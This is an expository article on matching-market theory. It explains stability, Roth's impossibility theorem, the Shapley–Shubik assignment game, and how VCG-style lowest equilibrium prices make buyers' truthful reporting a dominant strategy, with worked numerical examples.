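# Monetary transfers in matching markets: when payments make truthful reporting and stability compatible

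## Why can a market without money not be both stable and truthful?

A two-sided matching market has two kinds of agents, each of whom needs a partner of the other kind and cares which one. Examples are new doctors and hospitals, pupils and schools, and clients and freelancers on a jobs platform. In many of these markets, participants send rankings of possible partners to a central clearinghouse, which uses a fixed rule to turn them into a matching, a list of who goes with whom. Most American doctors find their first job this way, through the National Resident Matching Program, and New York and Boston reorganised their school admissions along similar lines.

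A clearinghouse may separate a doctor and a hospital who would both rather have each other, which gives them reason to ignore the result. It may also reward participants for misstating their preferences, so that the matching it computes suits the reported preferences rather than the real ones. Economists have known since 1982 that no rule avoids both problems in every market if it can only assign partners. A rule that can also transfer money between participants has more options.

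### Stability and deferred acceptance

The theory begins with *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage*, by the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley (1962). It uses the example of men and women who rank each other as spouses, and most later writers kept this example. A man and a woman block a matching if they are not partners but each prefers the other to the partner they have. *Deferred Acceptance Algorithms*, a survey by the economist Alvin Roth (2007), adds that a person can block alone if they would rather be single than with their partner. A matching is stable if nobody blocks it, alone or in a pair.

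It is not obvious that stable matchings always exist. Gale and Shapley gave the example of four students who must share two rooms. The first likes the second best, the second likes the third, the third likes the first, and all three rank the fourth last. Whoever rooms with the fourth student wants to leave, and one of the other two will always take the deserter in. Two-sided markets escape this trouble, and Gale and Shapley proved it with a procedure that economists now call deferred acceptance:

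1. Every man proposes to the woman he ranks first.
2. Every woman with acceptable proposals holds the best one and rejects the rest. She promises nothing yet.
3. Every rejected man proposes to the next woman on his list, and each woman compares the newcomers with the man she holds and again keeps only the best.

The third step repeats until no rejected man has anyone left to ask, and the women wait until then to accept the men they hold. The procedure stops because no man asks the same woman twice. Its result is stable. If a man prefers some woman to his own partner, he has already proposed to her and she has turned him down for someone she likes better. A woman only replaces the man she holds with one she likes better, so she also prefers her final partner to the man she turned down.

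Gale and Shapley showed that when the men propose, every man gets the best partner he has in any stable matching, so all the men prefer the same stable matching. The women get their favourite stable matching when they propose.

A rule is truthful, or strategy-proof, if no agent can gain by sending a false ranking, whatever rankings the others send. Honesty is then a dominant strategy. Under a weaker, Bayesian standard, honesty need only be an agent's best policy on average, given the agent's beliefs about the others and assuming that they are honest too.

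Deferred acceptance meets the stronger standard for the side that proposes. Lester Dubins and David Freedman proved this, and Roth (1982) proved it independently in *The Economics of Matching*. A man risks nothing by asking his favourite first, because the next woman on his list will still drop the man she holds if she likes the newcomer better. Ordinary admissions offer no such protection. Gale and Shapley mention the applicant who fears, perhaps with reason, that naming a college as his third choice will hurt his chances there. The first algorithm proposed for the American medical clearinghouse also made honest lists risky for students, and the organisers replaced it shortly before the opening match of 1952.

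### Roth's impossibility theorem

The side that receives proposals can sometimes gain by misreporting its preferences. Roth proved in 1982 that no rule that always yields a stable matching gives everyone an incentive to report truthfully. His 2007 survey contains a short proof with two men and two women, in which each man's first choice prefers the other man.

| | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
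| Paul | Rosa | Sonia |
| Quentin | Sonia | Rosa |
| Rosa | Quentin | Paul |
| Sonia | Paul | Quentin |

All four would rather have either partner than none, so a stable matching leaves nobody single, since a single man and a single woman would block it. That leaves two possible matchings. Pairing Paul with Rosa and Quentin with Sonia gives both men their first choice and both women their second. Pairing Paul with Sonia and Quentin with Rosa gives both women their first choice and both men their second. Both matchings are stable because in each, everyone on one side has their first choice and would not join a block.

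A stable rule has to select one of the two stable matchings. Suppose it selects the men's favourite, so that Rosa gets Paul. If Rosa submits a false list naming only Quentin, she declares Paul unacceptable, and the rule can no longer match her with him. It also cannot pair Quentin with Sonia and leave Paul and Rosa single, because Paul would rather have Sonia than nobody and Sonia prefers him to Quentin. The only stable matching for the submitted lists is the women's favourite, which matches Rosa with Quentin, her true first choice, so she gains by lying. If the rule selects the women's favourite instead, Paul can gain in the same way by striking Sonia from his list.

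The proof assumes only that the rule produces a stable matching for the preference lists it receives, so redesigning the procedure cannot avoid the impossibility.

### How far the theorem reaches

The two-by-two example depends on Rosa being able to refuse Paul outright. Sugano (2025), in *Minimizing Instability in Two-Sided Strategy-Proof Matching Mechanisms via Linear Programming*, points out that with two agents on each side and no right of refusal, there is a stable rule that is truthful for everybody. Rosa's only possible lie would then be to swap the two names. If she put Paul first, she and Paul would rank each other first, so a stable rule would match her with Paul anyway.

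With three men and three women, stability and truthfulness conflict even when everyone must marry, as Roth proved in 1982. Sugano's computer search found that, in a market of this size, every rule that is truthful for both sides and uses no lottery leaves at least two blocking pairs in its worst case. Lotteries reduce the instability but do not eliminate it. The best randomised rule that Sugano found has about a third of the average instability of a standard truthful rule in which agents pick partners in random order.

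Endriss proved that, under certain conditions, if a matching rule with given properties exists for some number of agents, one also exists for any smaller number. An impossibility found in a small market therefore also holds in larger ones. This made it possible to derive a strengthened form of Roth's theorem with a SAT solver, a program that tests whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once.

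The conflict arises because one set of preferences can have several stable matchings. Roth and Marilda Sotomayor showed in 1990 that whenever this happens, some agent can gain under any stable rule by submitting a false list. The agent need only end the list, as Rosa did, just after the best partner they could get in any stable matching.

Requiring only that honesty be a Bayesian equilibrium does not help much. Ehlers and Massó (2007), in *Incomplete Information and Singleton Cores in Matching Markets*, proved that honesty by everyone is an equilibrium of a stable rule exactly when every combination of preferences that the agents think possible has a single stable matching. (In their notion of equilibrium, honesty must be best for each agent however strongly he or she prefers one choice to the next.) Even a single stable matching may not suffice if the private information concerns quality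 and not taste. Dimitrov and Majumdar (2025), in *Incomplete Information and Matching of Likes*, study a market in which all firms want the ablest worker and all workers want the best firm, so stability requires matching like with like. A worker can gain there by overstating his or her ability. Announcing all the reported abilities to the firms removes this incentive if the firms' quality is public, but not if it is private.

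It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Ehlers and Massó cite a study of the lists that American doctors and hospitals submitted in five years between 1987 and 1996, which found surprisingly few stable matchings. This may mean that few participants could gain by lying, but some of the submitted lists may themselves have been false, and a false list can remove stable matchings, as Rosa's did. Theory gives better support. *Incentives and Stability in Large Two-Sided Matching Markets* (2009) shows that, under some regularity conditions, the share of participants who could gain from a lie when the others are honest shrinks towards zero as the market grows. Roth's theorem is therefore probably not a serious problem for a clearinghouse with some 20,000 graduates a year, but it is more of a concern for a platform that matches a handful of specialists with a handful of clients.

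### What money adds

In this literature, a market "without money" is one in which payments cannot adjust while the matching forms. Hospitals still pay their residents, but the salary is part of the job description, and a doctor's ranking already takes it into account.

When matches involve payments, economists usually assume that payoffs are quasi-linear, meaning that an agent's payoff is the value of the match plus any money received or minus any money paid. For example, suppose a market has two buyers, Ann and Bob, and two sellers, Carl and Dora, who can each serve one buyer. Ann values Carl's service at 10 and Dora's at 7, while Bob values them at 8 and 6. Providing the service costs Carl 2 and Dora 1. If Ann buys from Carl at a price of 5, her payoff is 10 − 5 = 5 and his is 5 − 2 = 3. At a price of 7, her payoff is 3 and his is 5. Their payoffs add up to 8 at any price, and this total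 is the pair's surplus.

Economists call this case transferable utility, because money moves payoff one for one from one partner to the other. Gale and Shapley's marriage model has non-transferable utility, so each match gives each partner a fixed payoff and neither can offer the other more. The same theory of stability covers both cases. When Shapley and Roth received the economics prize in 2012, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2012) explained stability first for games with transferable utility and then for marriages. Shapley had also built the standard matching model with money, the assignment game, with Martin Shubik.

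Prices carry information about how strongly people prefer one match to another, which rankings leave out. Ann and Bob both rank Carl above Dora, but their rankings do not show that Ann would lose 3 in value by switching to Dora while Bob would lose only 2.

Payments also change which matchings are stable. Suppose that in Roth's example a man's first choice is worth 4 to him, a woman's first choice is worth 3 to her, any second choice is worth 1, and staying single is worth nothing. In the women's favourite matching, Paul has Sonia, worth 1 to him, and Rosa has Quentin, worth 3 to her. If Paul offers Rosa 2.5 to match with him instead, he ends with 4 − 2.5 = 1.5 and she ends with 1 + 2.5 = 3.5. Both gain, so the matching is no longer stable. The men's favourite matching stays stable without any money changing hands. Paul and Sonia get 4 and 1 in it, a total of 5, but would get only 4 together,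 and the same holds for Quentin and Rosa. *Ordinal and cardinal solution concepts for two-sided matching* (2021) uses the term "no-trade matching" for a matching like this one, which stays the same when payments are available.

Payments also change Rosa's trick. Without money, she could declare Paul unacceptable, and no offer could overcome that. Demange and Gale (1985), in *The Strategy Structure of Two-Sided Matching Markets*, assume that every agent would accept any partner for a high enough payment, so Rosa could demand a high payment to match with Paul but could not rule him out. They concede that this is a strong assumption. In a labour market, it requires every worker to be at least minimally qualified for every job.

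Rosa may still lie about her price, but a payment can remove her reason to. With the numbers above, a false refusal that moves the market to the women's favourite matching raises her value from 1 to 3. It also raises Sonia's by 2 and lowers each man's by 3, so the other three lose 4 in total. If the platform charges Rosa that 4, lying leaves her with −1 instead of the 1 she would get by being honest.

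The same reasoning works in general. Let the platform choose the matching with the highest total of reported values, and set the payments so that

*Rosa's payoff = her value of the matching + the others' reported values of it − an amount that her report cannot change.*

Apart from the fixed amount, her payoff now equals the total that the platform maximises, calculated with her true value. If she reports truthfully, the platform picks the matching that makes this total as large as possible, so no false report can do better, whatever the others report.

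Sometimes an ordinary market price does this without any special charge. If Dora is absent, Ann and Bob compete for Carl, and any price from 8 to 10 is stable, since Bob will not pay more than 8 nor Ann more than 10. Demange and Gale work through this one-seller case, which is an auction. At the lowest stable price, 8, Ann gains nothing by lying, because the price depends on Bob's value, not hers. Her payoff of 2 also equals what her presence adds, since she and Carl create a surplus of 8 and Bob and Carl would have created 6. Bob could win only by claiming a value above 10, and he would then pay 10 for something worth 8 to him.

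The price that keeps both buyers honest gives Carl, the seller, a reason to lie. If he knows what Ann would pay, he can claim that his cost is just under 10 and push the price up to that level. Someone would have to fund any extra payment to keep him honest. Which agents can payments make truthful at a stable outcome, and who would fund those payments?

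## What do stable outcomes look like when partners can pay each other?

With only Ann, Bob and Carl in the market, any price from 8 to 10 is stable for Carl. Once Dora joins, each seller's price limits what the other can charge. Whether anyone has a reason to lie at a stable outcome depends on which prices are stable, and with several buyers and sellers it is not obvious that any are. Shapley and Shubik (1971), in *The assignment game I*, worked out the stable prices for markets in which each seller has one good and each buyer wants one.

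### The assignment game

Shapley and Shubik describe a market for houses. Let hᵢⱼ be the value that buyer i places on the house of seller j, and let cⱼ be the seller's cost, the lowest price at which seller j would part with it. The pair's surplus is then hᵢⱼ − cⱼ, whatever the price. A pair that could only lose by trading does not trade, and its surplus is zero:

*aᵢⱼ = max(0, hᵢⱼ − cⱼ)*

In the running example, the surpluses are:

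| | Carl (cost 2) | Dora (cost 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 − 2 = 8 | 7 − 1 = 6 |
| Bob | 8 − 2 = 6 | 6 − 1 = 5 |

If Ann buys from Carl and Bob from Dora, the total surplus is 13. If they swap sellers, it is 12. The best matching here includes the most valuable pair, but this isn't always the case. In Shapley and Shubik's example with three houses and three buyers, one pair could create a surplus of $9,000, more than any other pair. The best matching separates them and creates $16,000, while any matching that keeps them together creates at most $14,000. Heckman (2023), in *Notes on “Assignment Problems and the Location of Economic Activities”*, attributes this to opportunity cost, because matching two partners gives up the surplus they could have created with others.

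Shapley and Shubik treat the market as a game in which each group of agents has a worth, defined as the highest total surplus its members can create by trading among themselves. In the running example, the whole market is worth 13, Bob, Carl and Dora are worth 6 without Ann, and a group of sellers alone is worth nothing. The core is the set of payoffs that divide the whole market's worth so that every group gets at least its own worth. A market with ten agents has over a thousand groups, but we only need to check single agents and buyer-seller pairs, because a larger group can do no better than split into pairs and pool the proceeds.

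Besides transferable utility, the model assumes that anyone may pay anyone else and that goods are indivisible. Each seller has one unit and each buyer wants one. Shapley and Shubik thought transferable utility was most defensible in open markets, where people often trade with other people's money.

Much of this was already known. In 1957 Tjalling Koopmans and Martin Beckmann studied how to assign industrial plants to locations, one plant to each, so that the total value is as high as possible. They showed that rents on the locations can sustain the best assignment. Gale formally defined such equilibrium prices in 1960 and proved that they always exist, as Núñez and Rafels recount in *A Survey on Assignment Markets*. Shapley and Shubik started from individual values and costs, whereas Koopmans and Beckmann took the value of each pair as given. Shapley and Shubik also asked what every possible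 group could achieve. Solymosi (2023), in *Sensitivity of fair prices in assignment markets*, regards these as the two main differences between the models.

### The best matching and its dual

One can write a matching as a table of zeros and ones, with xᵢⱼ = 1 if buyer i buys from seller j. The best matching then solves this problem:

*maximise Σ aᵢⱼxᵢⱼ over all pairs,*

*subject to Σⱼ xᵢⱼ ≤ 1 for every buyer i, Σᵢ xᵢⱼ ≤ 1 for every seller j, and xᵢⱼ ≥ 0.*

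This is a linear programme, a problem whose objective and constraints are all linear. It permits fractions, as if Ann could buy half of Carl's service and half of Dora's, but fractions never raise the total surplus above that of the best complete matching. If Ann takes a share x of Carl and the rest of Dora, and Bob takes what remains, the total surplus is 13x + 12(1 − x) = 12 + x, which is highest at x = 1. A theorem of Garrett Birkhoff gives the same result in larger markets. Any table of fractions whose rows and columns each add up to 1 is a weighted average of complete matchings, so at least one of those matchings has a total surplus as high as the table's.

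Every linear programme has a dual, a second programme built from the same numbers. Here the dual has one unknown for each agent, uᵢ for a buyer and vⱼ for a seller:

*minimise Σ uᵢ + Σ vⱼ,*

*subject to uᵢ + vⱼ ≥ aᵢⱼ for every pair, with every uᵢ and vⱼ at least 0.*

If we read the unknowns as payoffs, the dual minimizes their total while ensuring that no pair could do better together. Solymosi calls payoffs that meet the constraints acceptable. Their total is at least the surplus of any matching, because each matched pair gets at least its surplus and everyone else gets at least zero.

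By the duality theorem, the lowest acceptable total equals the highest surplus. The mathematician Jenő Egerváry proved this for assignment problems in 1931. In the running example, payoffs of 7 for Ann, 5 for Bob, 1 for Carl and 0 for Dora are acceptable. They give Ann and Carl 8 together, Ann and Dora 7, Bob and Carl 6, and Bob and Dora 5. The four payoffs add up to 13, so no matching can create more. One matching creates 13, so no acceptable payoffs can add up to less.

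The lecture notes *The Assignment Game* (2011) prove without linear programming that equilibrium prices exist. Consider the price lists at which one can match every seller who charges more than cost with a buyer who likes that seller best. The condition holds trivially if all sellers charge their cost. Among all such lists, take the one with the highest sum, and match as many as possible of the buyers who would gain from trading. Suppose one such buyer still has no seller. Collect this buyer's favourite sellers, then the favourites of the buyers who hold those sellers, and so on until no new seller appears. Each collected seller has a buyer, because otherwise one could shift buyers along the chain to make room for the one left out. One could therefore raise all the collected sellers' prices by the same small amount, and their buyers would still like them best. The new list would have a higher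 sum, which is a contradiction. Every buyer who would gain from trading is therefore matched, so the prices are an equilibrium.

### Four descriptions of the same payoffs

Like the dual solutions and the core, stability and competitive equilibrium describe payoffs that should last in a market. An outcome is stable if nobody would rather be unmatched and no buyer and seller could agree on a price that makes both better off. A competitive equilibrium consists of a matching and a price for each seller, never below cost. Every buyer must get an option he or she likes best at those prices, with buying nothing worth zero, and unsold goods must be priced at cost. In the assignment game, all four descriptions give exactly the same payoffs. One can prove this by showing that each description implies the next and the last implies the first.

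1. *Every dual solution is in the core.* By the duality theorem, a dual solution shares out exactly the worth of the whole market. A smaller group creates its worth in pairs, and the dual constraints already give each pair at least its surplus, so the group gets at least its worth.
2. *Every core payoff is stable.* Take a core payoff and any best matching. Each matched pair gets at least its surplus and each unmatched agent gets at least zero, yet all the payoffs together only add up to the surplus of the matching. Each matched pair must therefore get exactly its surplus, and each unmatched agent exactly zero. No other pair can gain by trading, because uᵢ + vⱼ ≥ aᵢⱼ.
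3. *Every stable payoff is a competitive equilibrium payoff.* Let each seller charge pⱼ = cⱼ + vⱼ. If buyer i went to another seller k, the buyer would get hᵢₖ − cₖ − vₖ, which is at most aᵢₖ − vₖ and hence at most uᵢ. The buyer already has uᵢ, so no option is better. An unmatched seller has vⱼ = 0 and so charges cost. (A pair with no surplus to share counts as unmatched.)
4. *Every competitive equilibrium payoff is a dual solution.* Each buyer's payoff uᵢ is at least hᵢⱼ − pⱼ for every seller j. Adding the seller's payoff vⱼ = pⱼ − cⱼ cancels the price and leaves uᵢ + vⱼ ≥ hᵢⱼ − cⱼ, so the payoffs are acceptable. Their total is the surplus of the equilibrium matching. No acceptable total can be lower than the surplus of any matching, so this total is the minimum and the matching is a best one.

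The rules let any agent pay any other, but Step 2 implies that at a stable outcome the only payments go from buyers to their own sellers. A platform that sets stable prices therefore needs no subsidy and keeps no profit.

### Which matchings and which prices go together

By step 4, a stable matching always has the highest possible total surplus. Suppose a platform instead chooses a matching with less surplus, pairing Ann with Dora and Bob with Carl, so that the four share 12. To keep Ann and Carl from trading with each other, the platform must leave them at least 8 between them, and to keep Bob and Dora from doing the same, it must leave them at least 5. That takes 13, so whatever the prices, at least one of these two pairs can gain by trading with each other.

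*Stability in Online Assignment Games* (Martinez, Garrido-Lucero and Grandi, 2025) measures how far such a matching is from being stable in online markets, where agents arrive one after another and a platform may have to match some of them before it has seen the rest. If the platform chooses the prices well, the smallest subsidy that would make the matching stable equals the surplus the matching wastes. In the running example, that is 13 − 12 = 1. With prices of 3 for Carl and 1 for Dora, the wrong matching gives Ann 6, Bob 5, Carl 1 and Dora nothing. Only Ann and Carl could gain by trading with each other, and a subsidy of 1 to Ann is enough to stop them.

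Roth's theorem depends on preferences that have several stable matchings. With money, there is usually only one stable matching. Shapley and Shubik note that if the surpluses are random numbers, the matching with the largest total surplus is unique. Prices can still vary, so agents who want to manipulate a stable rule will mostly be trying to change a price rather than their partner.

When two matchings tie for best, every list of equilibrium prices works with both. This follows from step 2, which holds for any best matching. *The Outcome of Competitive Equilibrium Rules in Buyer-Seller Markets* (Pérez-Castrillo and Sotomayor, 2016) states the result for the assignment game, and *The Multiple-partners Assignment Game with Heterogeneous Sales and Multi-unit Demands* (Jaume, Massó and Neme, 2012) proves it for markets where agents trade several units. For example, if Ann valued Dora at 8 instead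 of 7, both matchings would create 13. Ann and Bob would each value Carl 2 more than Dora, and Carl's equilibrium price would always be exactly 2 above Dora's, so neither buyer would mind which seller they got.

Buyers can also often find the right seller without the platform's help, knowing only the prices and their own values. At prices of 6 for Carl and 3.5 for Dora, Ann would get 4 from Carl and 3.5 from Dora, while Bob would get 2 from Carl and 2.5 from Dora. Ann picks Carl and Bob picks Dora, which is the best matching. At some equilibrium prices, though, a buyer is indifferent between sellers. If Carl charges 3 and Dora 1, Bob gets 5 from either, and someone has to direct him to Dora.

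### The stable prices in the running example

Ann buys from Carl and Bob from Dora at every stable outcome, so the stable payoffs are all those, none of them negative, for which:

- Ann's and Carl's payoffs add up to 8
- Bob's and Dora's payoffs add up to 5
- Ann's and Dora's payoffs add up to at least 6
- Bob's and Carl's payoffs add up to at least 6

Dora's payoff is 5 minus Bob's, so the condition for Ann and Dora requires Ann to get at least 1 more than Bob. Carl's payoff is 8 minus Ann's, so the condition for Bob and Carl limits Ann to at most 2 more than Bob. Since no payoff is negative, Bob's payoff lies between 0 and 5, and Ann's therefore lies between 1 and 7. On a graph with Ann's payoff on the horizontal axis and Bob's on the vertical axis, the stable payoffs form a thin slanted strip with corners at (1, 0), (2, 0), (7, 5) and (6, 5).

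Ann's payoff is 10 minus Carl's price, and Bob's is 6 minus Dora's. In a stable outcome, Carl charges between 2 and 3 more than Dora. Ann values Carl's service 3 more than Dora's, so she stays with Carl as long as he charges at most 3 more. Bob values Carl's service 2 more than Dora's, so he stays with Dora as long as Carl charges at least 2 more. Dora's price can be anything from 1, her cost, to 6, Bob's value for her service.

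The difference between the two prices is almost fixed, but their level can vary widely. The sellers get 1 between them at the lowest possible prices and 12 at the highest, while Ann's lead over Bob never changes by more than 1. Shapley and Shubik found that, in general, the division between the two sides is fairly open, while the division within each side is fixed quite closely.

The range is wide here because there are only two agents on each side. To show the effect of more competition, Shapley and Shubik use a horse market from the Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk. Eight sellers each have one identical horse, which they value at $10 to $26, and ten buyers value a horse at $15 to $30. Five horses are sold, all at one price, which must be between $21 and $21.50. Below $21, at least six buyers would compete for at most five horses. Above $21.50, a sixth seller would want to sell.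 Shapley and Shubik expected the core to shrink in this way whenever traders become more numerous and varied, but they did not prove it.

They also saw a weakness in the core as a prediction. The buyer who values a horse at $21 buys nothing, yet his willingness to buy keeps the price from falling to $20. He could reasonably ask the sellers to pay him for staying in the market. The running example has a similar problem. Carl's payoff is at least 6 without Dora, because his price is at least 8, but it can be as low as 1 with her, so he might gain by paying her to stay away. The core does not account for such deals because it is defined using only the value a group's members can create by trading among themselves, and two sellers have nothing to trade. Whether such deals happen depends on factors outside the model, such as rules against collusion and the cost of bargaining.

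### Why all the buyers prefer the same prices

Ann and Bob agree on which stable prices are best, even though they compete for Carl. They can still disagree about two particular price lists. If Carl charges 6 and Dora 4, Ann gets 4 and Bob gets 2. If Carl charges 6.5 and Dora 3.5, Ann gets 3.5 and Bob gets 2.5. Taking the lower price for each seller from the two lists gives 6 for Carl and 3.5 for Dora. Carl then charges 2.5 more than Dora, which is within the stable range, and each buyer gets the better of his or her two payoffs. Ann has no reason to switch to Dora, because she was willing to stay with Carl when Dora charged 3.5 and he charged 6.5.

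Shapley and Shubik proved that if we take any two core payoffs and give each buyer the larger of his or her two payoffs and each seller the smaller, the result is also in the core. No buyer and seller can do better by trading with each other instead. The buyer gets at least as much as in the core payoff that the seller's amount comes from, and in that payoff the two already get at least the surplus they can create together. Both core payoffs also divide the same surplus between the same partners, so a buyer who gets more in one has a partner who gets less in it. The buyer's larger payoff and the seller's smaller one therefore add up to exactly their surplus.

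Mathematicians call a set with this property, and the corresponding property for the higher prices, a lattice. One list therefore has every seller's price at its lowest in any equilibrium. All the buyers like this list best and all the sellers like it least, so economists call it the buyer-optimal outcome. In the seller-optimal outcome, every price is the highest it can be in any equilibrium. Gale and Shapley had found that the members of each side also agree in this way in a market without money.

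Shapley and Shubik also explain the agreement by considering a stable outcome in which everyone gains, in a market with as many buyers as sellers. If every price falls by the same small amount, all the buyers benefit and their comparisons between sellers don't change, so the outcome stays stable. Prices can keep falling this way until some seller's gain reaches zero. In their market with three houses, the lowest equilibrium prices are $21,000, $20,000 and $19,000, and the highest are $23,000, $21,000 and $20,000. They proved that no two points of the core are further apart than the buyer-optimal and seller-optimal ones.

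### Formulas for the lowest and highest prices

In a stable outcome, no agent can get more than he or she adds to the worth of the market, because the others must get at least what they could create without that agent. Ann adds 13 − 6 = 7, so she can get at most 7. In the early 1980s, Gabrielle Demange and Herman Leonard independently showed that all buyers reach this limit together at the lowest equilibrium prices.

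This is because something must keep each price from falling further. Carl cannot charge less than 3, because Bob would then prefer him to Dora, and Dora cannot charge less than her cost. Now suppose that Ann leaves. Bob can buy from Carl at a price of 3 and still get 5, Carl still gets 1, and Dora sells nothing, but she was making no gain before. These three payoffs are stable in the smaller market, so they add up to its worth, 6, and Ann's 7 is exactly the rest of the full market's worth. The proof in *The Assignment Game* uses a chain like this one for any buyer. The chain always ends with a seller who charges cost or a buyer who gets nothing. Otherwise, all the prices along it could be slightly lower and still form an equilibrium.

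Turning payoffs into prices gives the formulas that Pérez-Castrillo and Sotomayor use:

*lowest price = seller's cost + worth of the market without the seller's buyer − worth of the market without either of them*

*highest price = seller's cost + worth of the whole market − worth of the market without the seller*

A seller who finds no buyer has a lowest price equal to their cost. Without Ann, the best match is Bob with Carl, worth 6. If Carl is also missing, it is Bob with Dora, worth 5. Without Bob, the best match is Ann with Carl, worth 8, with or without Dora. If only Carl is missing, the best match is Ann with Dora, worth 6, and if only Dora is missing, it is Ann with Carl, worth 8.

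| Seller | Lowest price | Highest price |
|---|---|---|
| Carl | 2 + 6 − 5 = 3 | 2 + 13 − 6 = 9 |
| Dora | 1 + 8 − 8 = 1 | 1 + 13 − 8 = 6 |

At the lowest prices, Ann gets 7, Bob 5, Carl 1 and Dora nothing. At the highest, Ann gets 1, Bob nothing, Carl 7 and Dora 5.

Núñez (2013), in *The assignment game*, points out that two linear programmes are enough to find the buyer-optimal outcome, so a large market does not require a separate problem for each missing agent. The first finds a best matching, and the second finds the core payoff with the highest total for the buyers, which is also the best for each buyer. Solymosi instead treats the sellers as points with distances between them. The distance from one seller to another is the extra surplus that the first seller's buyer would create with the second seller, and it can be negative. A seller's lowest stable payoff is the length of the longest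 route ending at that seller. A route can start at any seller, and a route with no steps has length zero. The route from Dora to Carl has length 6 − 5 = 1, because Bob would create 6 with Carl instead of 5 with Dora, so Carl's lowest payoff is 1. The route from Carl to Dora has length 6 − 8 = −2, which is shorter than the route with no steps, so Dora's lowest payoff is zero.

By the formula for the lowest price, Ann pays Carl 3, which covers his cost of 2 and the 1 that the rest of the market loses because Bob is matched with Dora instead of Carl. As in the market without Dora, this price does not depend on Ann's own values, so she has no reason to misreport them.

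## Which side can be made truthful by choosing the right stable prices?

Ann cannot change the price she pays Carl, but a false report might match her with a different seller on better terms, so we also have to check what she would pay every other seller. Suppose a platform knows the sellers' costs, collects the buyers' values, chooses a best matching and charges the lowest equilibrium prices. Demange proved in 1982 that no buyer can then gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Leonard (1983) independently proved the same theorem in *Elicitation of Honest Preferences for the Assignment of Individuals to Positions*. By symmetry, no seller can gain by misreporting a cost if the platform charges the highest equilibrium prices.

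In *The strategy structure of some coalition formation games*, Demange (2006) recalls that Leonard proved the theorem with linear programming, while she used a graph algorithm that also works as an auction. The theorem is easiest to understand through a more general method of getting people to report truthfully.

### VCG payments

William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed this method in separate papers between 1961 and 1973. It applies to almost any decision that affects several people, if their payoffs are linear in money. Everyone reports a value for each possible outcome, and the rule chooses the outcome with the highest total. Each agent then pays for the harm that his or her presence does to the others:

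*VCG payment = the highest total value the others could have without the agent − the total value the others get in the chosen outcome*

Honesty is best for the same reason it was for Rosa in Roth's example. The amount an agent's report cannot change is now the highest total the others could have without the agent, so an honest agent's payoff equals what his or her presence adds to the total.

If there is only one good for sale, the highest bidder pays the runner-up's value, as Ann did in the market without Dora.

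With both sellers present, we can count a seller's cost as a negative value. Without Ann, Bob would buy from Carl, and the others would have 8 − 2 = 6. With Ann, Bob gets a value of 6 by buying from Dora, while Carl and Dora bear costs of 2 and 1, so the others have 6 − 2 − 1 = 3. Ann's VCG payment is therefore 6 − 3 = 3. Without Bob, the others would have 10 − 2 = 8. With him, they have 10 − 2 − 1 = 7, so his payment is 1. These payments equal Carl's and Dora's lowest equilibrium prices, so the platform can pass them on to the sellers.

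In every assignment game, the lowest market-clearing prices equal the VCG payments, so buyers have no reason to hide their values from an auctioneer who uses those prices. *Note on VCG vs. Price Raising for Matching Markets* (Kern, Manthey and Uetz, 2016) writes out a proof because a popular textbook, and lecture notes based on it, had overlooked this equality. They recommended VCG payments on the ground that market-clearing prices require the auctioneer to know the buyers' true values.

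### Why a buyer cannot gain by lying

Let W be the worth of the whole market, W₋ᵢ its worth without buyer i, and W₋ᵢⱼ its worth without buyer i and seller j. By the formula for the lowest price, a buyer i who gets seller j pays

*pᵢⱼ = cⱼ + W₋ᵢ − W₋ᵢⱼ.*

The right-hand side does not depend on buyer i's report, because both worths exclude this buyer. In effect, the buyer faces a fixed price for each seller's item, and the report only determines which item the buyer gets.

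It remains to show that an honest report gets the best item on the menu. One possible matching pairs buyer i with some seller k and arranges everybody else as well as possible. It creates aᵢₖ + W₋ᵢₖ, which cannot exceed W. The buyer's payoff from seller k is therefore

*hᵢₖ − pᵢₖ = (hᵢₖ − cₖ) + W₋ᵢₖ − W₋ᵢ ≤ W − W₋ᵢ.*

An honest buyer gets exactly W − W₋ᵢ, which is never negative, so neither another seller nor buying nothing can be better.

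In the running example, the menus are:

| Buyer | Price for Carl | Price for Dora | Payoff from Carl | Payoff from Dora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 3 | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| Bob | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

If Ann tries to bargain by claiming that Carl is worth only 5 to her, the platform matches her with Dora instead, because that appears to create more surplus, and her payoff falls from 7 to 6. If she understates Carl's value by little enough to stay matched with him, the price is still 3, so she gains nothing.

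Bob's menu price for Carl is 4, although Carl's equilibrium price is only 3. At a price of 3, Bob likes both sellers equally, but he can't get Carl at that price by lying, because he has to displace Ann, who prefers Dora only when Carl costs more than 4. If Bob claims that Carl is worth 10 to him, the platform matches him with Carl, but Carl's lowest equilibrium price rises to 4, so Bob keeps 8 − 4 = 4 instead of 5.

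A buyer's report can change the prices that other buyers pay. If Bob claims that Carl is worth 7 to him instead of 8, Carl's price falls from 3 to 2. Ann then pays Carl 1 less, but Bob still pays Dora 1, so he gains nothing.

Sellers face the same kind of menu when the platform charges the highest equilibrium prices. Carl can sell to Ann at 9 or to Bob at 8, and neither price depends on the cost he reports. He still sells to Ann at 9 if he reports any cost below 9, but sells nothing and misses a gain of 7 if he reports a higher one.

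No other stable prices protect a side in this way. Demange shows that an agent can gain by lying whenever a rule selects a stable outcome that is not the agent's favourite. Suppose the rule would charge 6 for Carl and 3.5 for Dora, so that Ann keeps 4. She can claim that Carl is worth 3.1 to her and Dora nothing. The best matching for these reports still pairs her with Carl, because it creates 1.1 + 5 = 6.1, which is more than the 6 that Bob and Carl could create without her. A stable price cannot exceed her reported value, so she pays at most 3.1 and keeps at least 6.9. Sellers can also gain by lying whenever prices are below their highest equilibrium level.

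### Payoffs that are not linear in money

VCG payments require adding up everyone's values in money. This is reasonable for small payments, but a company that borrows to pay for a broadcasting licence may have less left to invest in using it. Morimoto and Serizawa (2015), in *Strategy-proofness and efficiency with non-quasi-linear preferences*, note that the price of a spectrum licence often equals or exceeds the bidder's annual revenue. The buyer's loss from paying another million then depends on how much the buyer is already paying. As a result, a pair no longer has a surplus that stays the same whatever price the partners agree on, and the market has no total worth to maximise.

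Demange and Gale proved in 1985 that the buyer-optimal outcome is truthful for buyers even in this case. They assume that enough money can make up for any partner, that each agent's payoff rises continuously with money, and that no money passes between agents on the same side. Sellers may offer different terms to different buyers. An outcome is not stable if, for some buyer and seller, the amounts of money each would need to be as well off together as they are now add up to less than zero, because the two could then pair up and share the money left over.

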